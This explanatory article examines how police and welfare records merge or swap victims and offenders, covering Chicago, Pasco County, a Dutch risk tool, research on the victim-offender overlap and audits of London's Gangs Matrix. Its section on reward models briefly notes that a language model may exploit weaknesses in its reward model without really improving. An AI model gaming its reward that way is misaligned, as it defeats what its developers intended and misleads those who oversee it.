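# When official records confuse victims with perpetrators, and what AI systems learn from them

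## What does it mean for a record to mix up victims and perpetrators?

Between 2012 and 2019, the Chicago Police Department scored people on how likely they were to become a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Someone likely to be shot could therefore get the same score as someone likely to shoot.

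Police forces, schools and welfare agencies sort people into categories so that staff can act on them, but the categories do not always separate people who did harm from people who suffered it. Sometimes one label covers both, and sometimes an officer writes down the wrong person. Institutions and researchers use such records to build predictive models, and a model trained on records that confuse the two groups will tend to reproduce the confusion. The problem also interests people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because developers train chatbots on recorded human judgements too. How far the comparison holds is an open question, since police files and ratings of chatbot answers are very different kinds of data.

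### Labels, roles and targets

An administrative label is a category that an institution gives a person or event for its own work, such as "gang member" or "party to violence". A role is the part a person actually played in a harmful event: victim, perpetrator, both or neither. Criminologists usually call a perpetrator an "offender". If a man punches a stranger in a bar and the stranger never hits back, he is the perpetrator and the stranger is the victim, regardless of how the police report labels them.

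A target is the quantity that developers train a model to predict. Often they cannot observe what they want to predict, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable substitute. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists some familiar examples: re-arrest in place of recidivism (a return to crime), the cost of a patient's care in place of medical need, and supervisors' reviews in place of job performance. In each case the proxy is the model's target, and the data do not include the thing people care about.

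Label noise is the difference between recorded labels and true ones, and it can be random or systematic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman et al., 2026) treats every label as a measurement, equal to the true value plus an error. The error comes partly from the item, which may be ambiguous, partly from the annotator, and partly from the circumstances at the time. In one example, an annotator without medical knowledge repeatedly marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. A tired annotator might judge a claim about Venus correctly on one occasion and wrongly on another. With more labels, errors from tiredness mostly cancel out, but errors from a gap in knowledge do not if the other annotators share it.

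### How a model fits a label

In supervised learning, developers start with many past cases. Each case has inputs (what somebody knew at the time) and a label (what happened later, or what somebody wrote down). An algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test the model on cases they held back.

*The Development and Validation of an Actuarial Risk Assessment Tool* (Assink, van der Put and Stams, 2016), for example, describes a Dutch project that used the police records of 2,254 people aged 12 to 18. All of them had come into contact with the police in 2007 as victims, witnesses or anything else except suspects. The label was whether the police registered them as a suspect in the following three years, and 357 of them (about 16%) were. Using 1,368 of the cases, the algorithm split the young people on the input that best separated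 those with a later suspect record from those without one, then split the resulting groups again, ending with ten. A new child's predicted risk is the share of children in the matching group who later got the label. Among the 886 cases that the researchers had held back, those shares ran from 5% to 43%.

That procedure uses suspicion as a proxy for offending, and the calculation is the same whether or not the suspects had really offended. More generally, supervised learning assumes that its labels accurately measure the concept the model is meant to learn, as Chew and colleagues point out, and the algorithm cannot check this for itself.

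A reward model scores an AI system's answers. Developers train it on human or AI judgements, then use it to train the system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method for language models, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. This is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Comparisons also help with inconsistent reward values, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). In an example from Liu and colleagues, somebody asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the human prefers that answer.

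The reward model gives each answer a number, r. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the fit. This is supervised learning again, with a person's choice as the label. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice, which in the South African example might have been the correct name, the caution or just the fuller answer.

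In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model without really improving. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the trained reward model as a "proxy for human preference", so it is a proxy measure, like re-arrest and medical cost.

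A learned objective is what a trained system actually predicts or pursues, which may differ from what its designers intended. (Liu and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, for the reward itself.) Suppose a police force wants to find future shooters and trains a model on a "party to violence" label. If the data contain many more victims than shooters, the model may mostly find future victims.

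### Four situations that look alike

People who complain that a record "confuses victims with perpetrators" can mean quite different things, and a remedy for one problem may be useless for another.

A merged label is a single label that applies to victims, perpetrators and people who are both. "Party to violence" is a clear example. The label can be accurate, with no label noise, if everyone who carries it has shot someone or been shot, but nobody can tell from the label which role a person had. This becomes a problem when someone reads the label, or a policy is written, as if it meant only one of those roles. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended that any future protocol consider whether a score indicates a likely victim, a likely offender or both.

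A record contains a swapped role when it names the victim as the perpetrator. Suppose a woman scratches her partner while escaping his attack, then calls the police. When the officers arrive, she is shouting, while he is calm and shows them the scratches. They record her as the suspect and him as the victim. The categories are fine but the entry is false, so this is label noise in the ordinary sense. The noise would be systematic if officers tended to believe whichever person was calmer.

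Past victimhood can also raise a person's score for offending, even when every record correctly lists the victim as a victim. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of 420 schoolchildren it thought could "fall into a life of crime". The office's intelligence manual counted a child as "at risk" if they had suffered abuse or neglect, or had witnessed violence at home. The office objected that the list was also meant to find children at risk of victimisation, self-harm and other troubles. If so, the list was closer to a merged label than to a forecast of crime. But the reporters found five passages in the manual about likely criminals and no mention of those other risks.

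The same sheriff ran a separate "prolific offender" score. The civil rights group CAIR Florida described the sheriff's manual in its *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022), a court filing seeking the sheriff's records. By its account, repeated appearances in incident reports counted towards the score even when the person appeared as a victim or witness. *Minor protection or major injustice* makes a similar criticism of ProKid, a Dutch police system for profiling children, arguing that its use frames them as potential perpetrators even where the police have them on file as victims of violence.

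Using victimhood this way is not automatically a mistake. If young victims go on to offend more often than other children, knowing who they are could help an agency offer help early. That was the aim of the Dutch tool for first-time offending, which its developers meant as a first screen before a referral to youth care. The Pasco office pointed to a 2015 study that linked multiple childhood traumas to serious violent crime. But David Kennedy, a criminologist whose work the Pasco manual cites, told the reporters that the associations were "extremely weak" and that using them to make predictions about individuals went against the science.

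The Dutch tool predicts moderately well as a whole, but one of its inputs can still be flawed. Assink and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the number of times a young person had been recorded as a victim and a later suspect record (−0.04, not statistically significant). The correlation was 0.26 for the total number of incidents in any role other than suspect, which is the count the finished tool uses. A Dutch-born boy of fifteen with one incident on file falls in a group where 11% later became suspects. With three incidents, he falls in a group where 43% did, even if he was the victim of a robbery each time. A simple correlation cannot rule out that victimhood matters for some kinds of children, but the tool cannot distinguish a boy who has been robbed three times from one whom officers keep noticing on street corners.

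Finally, a person may be both victim and perpetrator, in which case a record of both roles is correct and a record of only one would leave out a fact. American police forces report crimes through the *National Incident-Based Reporting System*, which has a code for this. The *2025.0 NIBRS User Manual* (2025) lists "Victim Was Offender" among the possible relationships between the people in an incident, for cases such as a barroom brawl with many arrests, two people who kill each other, or a domestic dispute in which both husband and wife face assault charges.

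| Situation | Example | Mistake, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Merged label | "Party to violence" in Chicago | None in the label itself; the error comes when someone reads it as one role |
| Swapped role | Officers enter an attacked woman as the suspect (invented case) | The entry is false |
| Past victimhood as an input | Abuse counts towards "at risk" of crime in Pasco County | The records may be true; the inference from victim to future offender may be weak, or the response harmful |
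| Both roles | Two men in a brawl each hit the other | None |

The situations can occur together. Chicago's model predicted a merged label, and one of its inputs was the number of times a person had already been a shooting victim.

### Why true double roles make the subject hard

Criminologists have long observed a victim-offender overlap, meaning that people who offend are more likely than others to have been victims, and the reverse. An auditor therefore can't find errors just by searching a database for people listed as both victims and perpetrators, because many of those listings are correct. Some people were victims in March and perpetrators in September. Their two records correctly describe different events, and only a label attached to the whole person, like "gang member", conflates them.

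Separating victims from perpetrators is harder still within a single event. In the American code's example of a husband and wife who both face assault charges, the charges record what the authorities decided had happened. If both spouses attacked each other, "Victim Was Offender" is right. If he attacked her, she fought back, and the officers charged both because they could not tell who started it, the code is the same, but it is wrong about her. A hundred such records would have identical codes whether eighty of the fights were mutual or only twenty, and a model trained on them would learn the same thing in either case.

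Forcing everyone into a single role would correct some of those records and falsify others. Telling the true double roles from the false ones requires evidence from outside the database, such as witness statements, injuries, video or a later review of the case.

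## How often are victims and offenders the same people?

Anywhere from under a tenth to more than half of offenders have also been victims, depending on which acts researchers count and where they get their data. *The Developmental Nature of the Victim-Offender Overlap* (Beckley, Caspi and colleagues, 2017) reports that 59% of British 18-year-olds who admitted an offence in a survey had also been victims. *Victims, offenders and victim-offender overlaps of knife crime* (Bailey, Harinam and Ariel, 2020) reports that 8% of the knife offenders in four years of police records from the Thames Valley, west of London, had also been victims of knife crime.

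### From homicide files to surveys

Some of the earliest evidence came from homicides. In *Patterns in Criminal Homicide* (1958), Wolfgang used Philadelphia Homicide Squad files to study 588 victims and 621 offenders between 1948 and 1952. In 150 of the 588 killings, or 26%, the victim had been the first to strike a blow or use a deadly weapon, according to a literature review by Dietz, *Victim-Precipitated Criminal Homicide*. These victims were more likely than other homicide victims to have police records, including for violence, and their killers were less likely to have one. Wolfgang concluded that chance probably often decided which of two potential offenders died. In *Victim Precipitation*, Muftic and Hunt (2013) later found the same concentration of victims with criminal histories among 895 homicide incidents in Dallas.

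One weakness of homicide files is that the victim cannot dispute the account of who started the fight, which may have come mainly from the killer. Curtis, another researcher Dietz cites, thought that in many killings over trivial quarrels, who became the victim and who the offender depended mostly on who struck first, with what weapon, and how the police handled the report.

Interviews with living people avoid that problem. Thornberry and Singer (1979), in *Victims and Offenders*, drew on a study of 9,945 young people born in 1945 and raised in Philadelphia. Researchers followed a random sample of 975 to the age of 30 and interviewed 567 of them at 26. Victims and offenders overlapped significantly. Singer (1987) analysed the 567 further in *Victims in a Birth Cohort* and found that a person's own delinquency and crime predicted victimisation better than social background did, although race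 accounted for a substantial part of the relationship.

Large victim surveys, which began in the 1970s, made it hard to dismiss the overlap between victims and offenders as peculiar to poor American neighbourhoods. British Crime Survey data, for example, showed it in the general population, as Berg and Schreck (2022) recount in *The Meaning of the Victim–Offender Overlap for Criminological Theory and Crime Prevention*.

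Jennings, Piquero and Reingle (2012) reviewed 37 studies from 1958 to 2011 and found considerable support for the overlap in 31 and mixed or limited support in six. This count is good evidence that the association is common, but it doesn't show how large the association is, because a weak one may count the same as a strong one. Beckley and colleagues list correlations from earlier studies between 0.24 and 0.50 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), which are large for criminology.

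More recent reviewers disagree about what the association means. Berg and Mulford (2020), in *Reappraising and Redirecting Research on the Victim-Offender Overlap*, examined 78 publications and summarised 18 key empirical studies more closely. They accepted that the association is strong but called its scientific meaning unclear, partly because researchers had rarely tested many of the promising explanations. Berg and Schreck are more confident and think the association rules out some theories of crime. They report a positive correlation nearly everywhere researchers have looked, though a stronger one in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Both reviews are narrative, meaning that the reviewers weighed the studies without pooling them into one estimate.

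Berg and Schreck also leave out child abuse, elder abuse and crimes against people in custody, because those victims had no realistic choice in what happened. So their broad conclusion doesn't cover the abused children that the Pasco County sheriff's office classed as at risk of a life of crime.

### A twin study of childhood adversity

Beckley and colleagues did have data on abused children. Their study followed 2,232 twins from age 5, all born in England and Wales in 1994 and 1995, and 93% took part at 18. Interviewers asked about 20 kinds of victimisation since age 12, including assaults, property crime and online harassment. Participants then answered questions on a computer about committing 33 kinds of offence in the previous year, because teenagers report their own crimes more accurately that way.

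Of the 1,897 people whom the researchers sorted into groups, 546 were both victims and offenders, 312 were only victims, 380 were only offenders and 659 were neither. So 64% of victims had offended, compared with 37% of non-victims. The correlation between the number of kinds of victimisation and the number of kinds of offence was 0.42. But a single act of vandalism was enough to count someone as an offender, and about half of the participants had committed at least one of the listed offences.

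The researchers also counted how many of 19 childhood adversities each person had experienced, including physical abuse, domestic violence, bullying and a dangerous neighbourhood. People who were neither victims nor offenders averaged 2.3 adversities, those with one role about 3, and those with both 4.2. Each extra adversity raised the odds of having both roles rather than just one by about 12%. But adversity explained little of the overlap. When the researchers held the number of adversities constant, the correlation between victimisation and offending fell only from 0.42 to 0.38.

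Physical abuse is the item most relevant to whether abused children should be listed as future criminals. The researchers counted 91 of the young people as having suffered it. At 18, 63 of them (69%) admitted an offence in the past year, compared with 48% of the others. Abuse was a warning sign, but admitting an offence was also common among teenagers with no history of it.

### Why a strong association doesn't make the groups the same

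According to ICJIA's *The Victim-Offender Overlap*, from a state research agency in Illinois, most offenders have been victims but most victims do not become offenders. Both statements can be true because there can be many more victims than offenders. Imagine a town of 1,000 people with 200 victims and 100 offenders, 60 of whom are both:

| | Offender | Not an offender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
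| Victim | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not a victim | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Here 60% of offenders are victims. To measure the association, criminologists often use an odds ratio. A victim's odds of being an offender are 60 to 140, or about 0.43, while a non-victim's are 40 to 760, or about 0.053. Dividing the victim's odds by the non-victim's gives

(60 × 760) / (140 × 40) ≈ 8.1

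An odds ratio of 8.1 is a strong association, since 1 would mean none. The correlation in this table is 0.33, well within the range that criminologists find in real data. Yet 140 of the 200 victims, or 70%, have not offended. Even if all 100 offenders were also victims, half of the victims would not have offended.

If the police put every victim and offender in the town under one heading, as some police intelligence lists do, 140 of the 240 names on the list (58%) would be those of people who had only been victims.

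Real data show the same difference between the strength of an association and the makeup of the groups. In *Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Germany*, Schemmel, Maciey and Goede (2025) asked men about violence in their relationships over their lifetimes. For physical violence, 16.0% had been only victims, 5.4% only perpetrators, 13.5% both and 65.1% neither. Pushing a partner counted as physical violence, and the response rate was 10.7%, so the exact percentages may not hold for German men in general.

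In the Thames Valley, Bailey and colleagues counted 6,896 knife-crime victims and 7,231 offenders, with 610 people in both groups. About 84 of every 1,000 offenders were also victims, whereas the area had only about 3 victims for every 1,000 residents. Using the area's 2.34 million residents as the population, offenders' odds of also being victims were around 34 times those of non-offenders. This is a rough calculation, since visitors commit and suffer crimes too, and young men make up much of both groups, which would create some association by itself.

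| Data | Odds ratio | Offenders who were also victims | Victims who were not offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented town | 8.1 | 60% | 70% |
| Beckley and colleagues, any listed act | 3.0 | 59% | 36% |
| Schemmel and colleagues, physical partner violence | 10 | 71% | 54% |
| Bailey and colleagues, knife crime | about 34 | 8% | 91% |

Knife crime has the highest odds ratio, even though the fewest of its victims were offenders, so a strong association is a poor basis for judging whether a particular victim has offended.

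Berg and Schreck argue that criminologists have yet to make a plausible case that separate processes create victims and offenders. They may well be right, but two outcomes can share a cause without usually occurring in the same person. Smoking, for example, causes both lung cancer and heart disease, but most heart patients don't have lung cancer.

### Surveys and official records

Surveys pick up crimes that nobody reported, including minor ones, but they rely on people's memory and honesty. They can also miss context. Schemmel and colleagues could not tell whether a man who had both hit and been hit was defending himself, or even whether both happened in the same relationship.

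Police records cover only the events that reach the police, so they can miss that someone is both a victim and an offender. Suppose the police in the invented town learn of half of the victims and half of the offenders, and that learning of a person's victimisation makes them no more or less likely to learn of that person's offending. Of the 60 people who are both, 15 will appear in the records as both, 15 as victims only, 15 as offenders only and 15 not at all. The police will have 50 offenders on file, and only 30% of them will also be on file as victims, although 60% of the town's offenders are victims.

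Records can also exaggerate the overlap. Bailey and colleagues warn that officers often suspect people they already know, which may inflate the number of crimes linked to known offenders. If officers also become quicker to suspect someone they first met as a victim, some of the recorded overlap will come from police attention.

Measured rates of victimization can also depend on which official source is used. *Parental Incarceration and Children’s Risk of Violent Victimization* used Finnish registers covering about a million children born between 1987 and 2003. Among those with a parent who had been in prison, the police register listed 12.2% as victims of violence before they turned 18, while the medical register listed 1.3%.

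Even within one police database, the share of victims who are also offenders depends on which offences count. Only 9% of the Thames Valley's knife victims were also knife offenders, but among victims whom the police could link to a known attacker, 40% had some earlier offence on file, as did 74% of the attackers. *Victimization and Perpetration of Sexual Violence in College Men* cites research in favour of comparing victimisation and offending of the same type, for instance sexual victimisation with sexual offending. This gives a clearer answer about one kind of harm, but it leaves out cases such as a robbery victim who later sells drugs.

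Beckley and colleagues checked their results against the UK's Police National Computer. Victims with an offence on record still had more childhood problems than victims without one. The survey had shown a clear difference between people with both roles and people who were only offenders, but this difference was no longer significant in the police data, probably because anyone with a police record was already at the high-risk end.

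### Competing explanations

One possibility is that the same circumstances lead to both victimisation and offending. Twin studies can help test this, because identical twins share all their genetic variation and fraternal twins share half on average. If genes caused most of the overlap, one twin's victimisation should predict the other twin's offending much better in identical pairs. Beckley and colleagues found almost no difference, with correlations of about 0.25 for identical twins and 0.23 for fraternal twins. They estimated that 40% of the association came from surroundings that twins share, 37% from experiences that only one twin had, and 22% from genes. These estimates are very uncertain (the range for genes was 0 to 56%), and two earlier twin studies attributed most of the association to genes.

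The Finnish data also fit an explanation based on circumstances. Across all registers, 12.8% of the children with an imprisoned parent were victims of violence before 18, compared with 3.4% of other children. A parent's imprisonment isn't something the child did, though it may go along with poverty, violence at home or inherited traits.

Risky routines may also help explain the overlap. A teenager who spends his weekends drinking with friends who like to fight is more likely to hit someone and more likely to get hit. Several studies that Berg and Schreck review found that the overlap remains when researchers compare people with similar routines, which suggests that routines aren't the full explanation. But those researchers mostly used crude measures, like the number of nights out, without asking what people were doing when the crime happened. Crime may itself be a risky routine. A drug dealer,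 for example, spends time around other offenders and can't easily call the police when somebody robs him.

If retaliation explains the overlap between victims and offenders, the same two people should swap roles. Bailey and colleagues looked for this in 7,044 linked knife incidents and found 33 pairs in which the victim later attacked the attacker, accounting for 66 incidents, or under 1% of the total. In 12 of the pairs the counter-attack came within a minute, which could as easily be self-defence as revenge. The police data would miss a victim who took revenge with his fists, attacked his enemy's brother or never reported the first stabbing. Still, the figure is too low for direct revenge with knives to explain much knife crime in the Thames Valley. Other places may differ. The same researchers cite a Boston neighbourhood where 85% of gunshot injuries happened within a network of 763 people.

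Finally, being a victim may itself make someone more likely to offend. *Reframing the Victim–Offender Overlap* (Alexander and Kerig, 2025) proposes that "moral injury" plays a part in this among adolescents. Moral injury is distress after events that violate a person's deeply held moral beliefs, and researchers have mostly studied it in military veterans. Alexander and Kerig accept that childhood trauma raises the risk of offending, but say the mechanisms are not well understood.

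To test whether trauma leads to offending, researchers need to know whether the victimisation came first. The twin study can't show this, because its questions covered six years of victimisation and only one year of offending. Surveying people repeatedly is better, but Berg and Schreck point out that a lot can happen between surveys, and that a person can be victim and offender in the same fight. Longitudinal studies that adjust for earlier differences between people still find an overlap, so those differences probably don't fully explain it. However, among young people with no suspect record in the Dutch police data, past victimisation had essentially no correlation with becoming a suspect later.

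These four explanations can all be true at once. The evidence is strongest for shared surroundings, but no one has found a factor that fully explains the overlap.

### The trauma-informed critique

Kunst (2026), in *Reconsidering the victim–offender overlap through a trauma-informed lens*, argues that researchers view the overlap too narrowly, lack a theory that explains it and have neglected its implications for criminal justice. For violent crime, Kunst proposes an alternative based on the premise that both victimisation and offending can result from trauma and can also cause it. For example, a man might attack someone because of what he suffered as a child, and then be traumatised by what he did. Counting the people who have been both victims and offenders would miss the trauma caused by offending.

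Kunst's complaint about theory seems too strong, given how many explanations criminologists have proposed and tested. The criticism that the concept is too narrow is more convincing. When a gang forces a 14-year-old to carry drugs, for example, the exploitation and the offence are the same conduct. *Child criminal exploitation and the victim–offender overlap* (2026) takes a trauma-informed approach to such children in the United Kingdom, where prosecutors currently pursue the exploiters under the Modern Slavery Act 2015 and the government has proposed a dedicated offence. *Violent Victimization Histories and the Victim-Offender Overlap among Incarcerated Youth* (2026) extends the research to young people in custody in Taiwan, a group that Berg and Schreck's review left out.

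A broader concept will count more people as both victims and offenders, which makes it more important to record what happened to them separately from what they did. Courts can already do this at sentencing. *Using Trauma Theory to Explain the Victim-Offender Overlap and Examining Its Relevance* examines 20 sets of sentencing remarks from South Australia, where judges consider a defendant's background, including any victimisation. A judge can give weight to that history without changing the conviction.

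### What a record-keeper can conclude

Many people really are both victims and offenders, so a database should be able to record both roles for the same person. Because of this overlap, a detective interviewing a stabbing suspect might also ask whether anyone is threatening him. Victim support services have no good reason to turn away people with convictions.

The overlap can't fill in a missing role. If an officer in the invented town guessed that every victim was also an offender, he would be wrong about 140 of the 200 victims. The other 60 would be offenders, three times as many as he could expect among 200 residents picked at random. Victimisation could therefore be useful in a forecast, but it would still be a bad reason to write "offender" in anyone's file.

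## What have audits of police intelligence databases found?

After the riots of 2011, London's main police force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), created a list of gang members called the Gangs Violence Matrix, or Gangs Matrix, which it kept for twelve years. The list gave each person a single colour to show both how dangerous they were and how much danger they were in. At its peak in 2017 it held about 3,800 people, nearly all of them male. A regulator found that it did not properly separate victims from offenders, and the Mayor's office reviewed it several times. Audits of similar databases in California, Chicago and New York mostly found other kinds of error.

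### How the Gangs Matrix graded people

According to the Metropolitan Police, officers could add a name to the list only if they had identified the person as a gang member and had reliable intelligence from more than one source. The sources could be the police, partner agencies or people in the community. A gang meant a fairly lasting, mostly street-based group of young people who saw themselves as a group, were seen as one by others, and took part in crime and violence. Under this rule, being the victim of a gang was not enough to put someone on the list.

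Officers then scored each person on violence and weapons offences, on intelligence that he had access to weapons, and on whether he was involved in gang violence or at risk from it. Drug offences didn't count. The police also scored and ranked listed people as victims, as MOPAC's *Gangs Matrix Review* (2018) explains. (MOPAC is the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, which oversees the Met.)

Everyone received a single grade of red, amber or green based on these scores. The Met said the colour showed "the level of risk (victim) or harm (offenders)". So a young man who had stabbed two people and one who had been stabbed twice by a rival gang could both be graded red.

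The Mayor's office explained the colours differently. In its press release *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018), red meant the highest risk of offending and green the lowest. If the Met's version was right, anyone who relied on the Mayor's would mistake a red-graded victim for a dangerous offender. If the Mayor's was right, a repeat victim who had never hurt anyone would be graded green, which would hide the danger he was in. Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws* reports that the Met declined to explain its scoring when a trade magazine asked, so outsiders could not tell which version was right.

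By the Met's account, the grade was a merged label. It also came with a second claim, that the person belonged to a gang, which could be false.

### What the Information Commissioner found

Amnesty International raised concerns about the list, and in October 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, began to investigate. In November 2018 it served the Met with an enforcement notice, its toughest sanction short of prosecution. The ICO had found that the Met constantly failed to distinguish properly between dangerous offenders and their victims, according to BBC News' *Met Police's gangs database shared victims' data*. James Dipple-Johnstone, the deputy commissioner, told the BBC that practice varied and that, in the poor cases, the records could fail to show that the police had listed someone because he was a victim.

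StopWatch, a group that campaigns for fair policing, also found that the police wrongly presumed victims of gang crime to have gang ties themselves. This error differs from the merged grade, where a gang member who has been stabbed is rightly on the list but his colour doesn't show his role. A bystander stabbed by a gang shouldn't be on the list at all. Neither error is a swapped role in the strict sense, since nobody recorded the victim as the attacker.

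Outside the police, though, the result could be much the same. The Met shared the list with housing associations, local authorities, schools, job centres, the Crown Prosecution Service and the UK Border Agency, partly to disrupt gang members by pursuing them over lesser matters, which the BBC called an "Al Capone" approach. The recipients did not know that some of the names belonged to repeat victims or to associates of more serious gang members. A housing officer who received such a name would reasonably assume it belonged to a gang criminal. Computer Weekly reported that some people discovered they were on the list only when they lost a job opportunity or faced eviction.

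Boroughs shared the information in different ways. An Amnesty researcher told Computer Weekly that one borough emailed its list to everyone due at a meeting, while another thought it so sensitive that it would only project it on a screen. StopWatch also notes that the police kept some removed names on an informal list of "gang associates".

The ICO also objected that the Met kept processing the data of "a considerable number" of people with a risk score of zero as though they were still connected with gangs. The Mayor's review put them at 38% of the list at any one time, and Amnesty put them at 40%. Some of these people may not have been victims, since someone could also score zero because he had left a gang years earlier, or because he had gang friends but no part in their violence. The BBC reported that the Met had shared data on "hundreds of victims" who weren't involved in gang crime,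 but the zero scores can't confirm that number.

Violent offenders are often victims of violence themselves, so even an accurate list of gang members would include many victims. Amnesty's finding that 75% of those listed had been victims of violence therefore doesn't mean that the police wrongly listed 75% of them.

The ICO accepted that tackling gang violence was a valid purpose, so it let the Met keep the database but ordered it to make sure that the list "clearly distinguishes between victims of crime and offenders", among other changes. The Met stopped circulating whole lists and began negotiating data-sharing agreements with each borough. In February 2020 the ICO declared itself satisfied and discharged the notice, according to MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021). The ICO's web page *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* still describes the way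 the Met had used the database as unlawful.

### What the Mayor's office found

The Mayor's first review, in December 2018, covered more than 7,000 people who had been on the list at some point. They stayed on it for more than two years on average, and 80% of those on it were Black. MOPAC recommended that the Met reconsider everyone graded green, starting with those who scored zero.

The Met did so in 2019, reviewing 1,338 people and removing 488 of them (36%). A second MOPAC report, published in 2021, examined what happened to 583 green-graded people who had left the list between May 2018 and May 2019. Of these, 81% faced no charge in the six months before or after removal, and 12% faced a new charge in the six months after. The group as a whole had also suffered very little recorded crime, although MOPAC considered its data on victimisation less reliable. MOPAC concluded that the Met had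 been right to remove most of them.

If so, many of the people in green were neither current offenders nor current victims. The Met had kept their names too long, which is a different fault from confusing victims with perpetrators.

According to the same report, the Met's own rule required two or more pieces of evidence of gang membership for a person to be entered on the list. In a snapshot of 2,727 people, the Met could find that evidence in the intelligence logs of only 696, or 26%, and staff had added it for 527 of those during the review itself. The Met therefore couldn't readily justify listing about three quarters of the people. This doesn't prove that they weren't in gangs, since the evidence may have been in another file or in an officer's memory.

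The list kept shrinking, and by December 2021 it held 1,933 people. Yearly snapshots in MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022) show that the proportion graded green hardly changed.

| Autumn of | People on the list | Graded green | In custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,331 | 54% | 29% |
| 2017 | 3,783 | 64% | 32% |
| 2018 | 3,230 | 65% | 35% |
| 2019 | 2,746 | 65% | 42% |
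| 2021 | 2,012 | 65% | 37% |

Imprisonment may be one reason. Among listed people in custody, the share rated green rose from 63% in 2018 to 69% in 2021, perhaps because their old offences stopped counting while they had little chance to commit new ones on the street.

MOPAC's analysts also built a statistical model of who ended up on the list between January 2019 and February 2021. It accounted for about 30% of the variation.

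| Characteristic | Effect on the likelihood of being on the list |
|---|---|
| Previous robbery suspect | 4.8 times more likely |
| Offends in groups | 4.2 times more likely |
| Male | 3.8 times more likely |
| Previous murder suspect | 2.3 times more likely |
| Black | 1.9 times more likely |
| Victim of the most serious violence | 5.7 times less likely |
| Victim of robbery | 8.3 times less likely |

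A record of offending made a person much more likely to be on the list, while a record of serious victimisation made them less likely to be on it. This is the best evidence that the police weren't simply filling the list with victims.

But the model covers a period after the ICO's notice, when the Met was already removing people, so it can't show how officers chose names in 2012 or 2017. It also can't show whether the victims on the list belonged there. Most robbery victims in London have nothing to do with gangs, so they would look unlikely to be listed even if the few on the list were all there by mistake.

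Black people were more likely to be included even after the analysts allowed for offending history. Among under-25s, Black people made up 22% of Londoners, 69% of those the police proceeded against for personal robbery and 76% of those on the list. MOPAC didn't establish why, but said it could not rule out ethnicity as an influence.

Additions also varied by borough. In the year to May 2020, 58% of all additions came from Islington and Camden, two of London's 32 boroughs. In autumn 2019, one borough more than doubled its list in a month by adding 71 people at a time of gang tension. The same young man might therefore have been listed in one part of London and not in another.

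### The list and London's homicides

According to Mayor's office figures reported by BBC News, a fifth of London's murder victims in the first nine months of 2018 were already on the Gangs Matrix, as were almost half of the suspects charged in connection with 100 killings.

Those are striking proportions for a list of about 3,400 people in a city of nearly nine million. Even allowing for young men running a much higher risk than other Londoners, the police had clearly found a group in unusual danger. This is evidence that the list was more than a set of names gathered haphazardly on the street.

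The list was far less informative about any one person. If there were about 100 murder victims in those nine months, some 20 of them were on the list, or 0.6% of everyone on it. Because the list included both future victims and future suspects, a person's presence on it also gave an officer little idea whether to warn him or watch him. The officer would have needed to read the rest of the file, which many of the agencies that received the names did not have.

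### Did being on the list reduce violence?

The Met's main defence was that the Gangs Matrix saved lives. It cited the Mayor's analysis, which covered some 7,000 people. The share who received a conviction, caution or warning rose before the police listed them, fell sharply once they were on the list, and fell more gradually after they came off it. Victimisation also fell. "From this we can infer the GVM [Gangs Matrix] is key in reducing risk", the Met wrote. The Mayor also announced that the list had a positive impact on offending and victimisation.

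The figures don't justify that conclusion, because offending would probably have fallen anyway. Police list people when their recent behaviour looks worst, and a person's worst period is usually followed by a more typical one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If 1,000 young men each have a constant 20% chance of being convicted in any year, about 200 will be convicted in the first year. Suppose the police put those 200 on a list that nobody ever looks at. The next year, about 40 of them will be convicted again. Convictions in the listed group will have fallen by 80%, even though the list had no effect. Over the same period, convictions among the 800 unlisted men will have risen from none to about 160, so a careless comparison between the groups would make the list look even more effective.

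Real offending is less random than that, and the gradual rise before listing suggests that many of these young men really were getting into more trouble. Their age could account for some of the rise and some of the later fall. New entrants were around 18 to 20 on average, and many people who offend in their late teens stop in their twenties. Prison could also explain some of the fall, because about a third of listed people were in custody at any time and had little opportunity to commit or suffer a street stabbing. Unless researchers count only the days each person spent at liberty, they will credit the list with reductions caused by imprisonment.

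Selection could also explain why the improvement lasted after people left the database. The Met removed names when it had no recent intelligence about them, so the people removed were disproportionately those who had already calmed down.

The list may still have kept some people alive, through a visit from a mentor or a move to a safer flat, and close police attention may have deterred others. But MOPAC acknowledged in 2018 that it could not identify the specific reasons for the falls, because partner agencies had too little data. In October 2019, the Met's intelligence staff asked the force's twelve local commands what help listed people had received. Two replied, and neither gave much detail. A fair test would compare listed people with unlisted people of the same age and recent record. The differences between boroughs might have made such a comparison possible.

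### Closure and replacement

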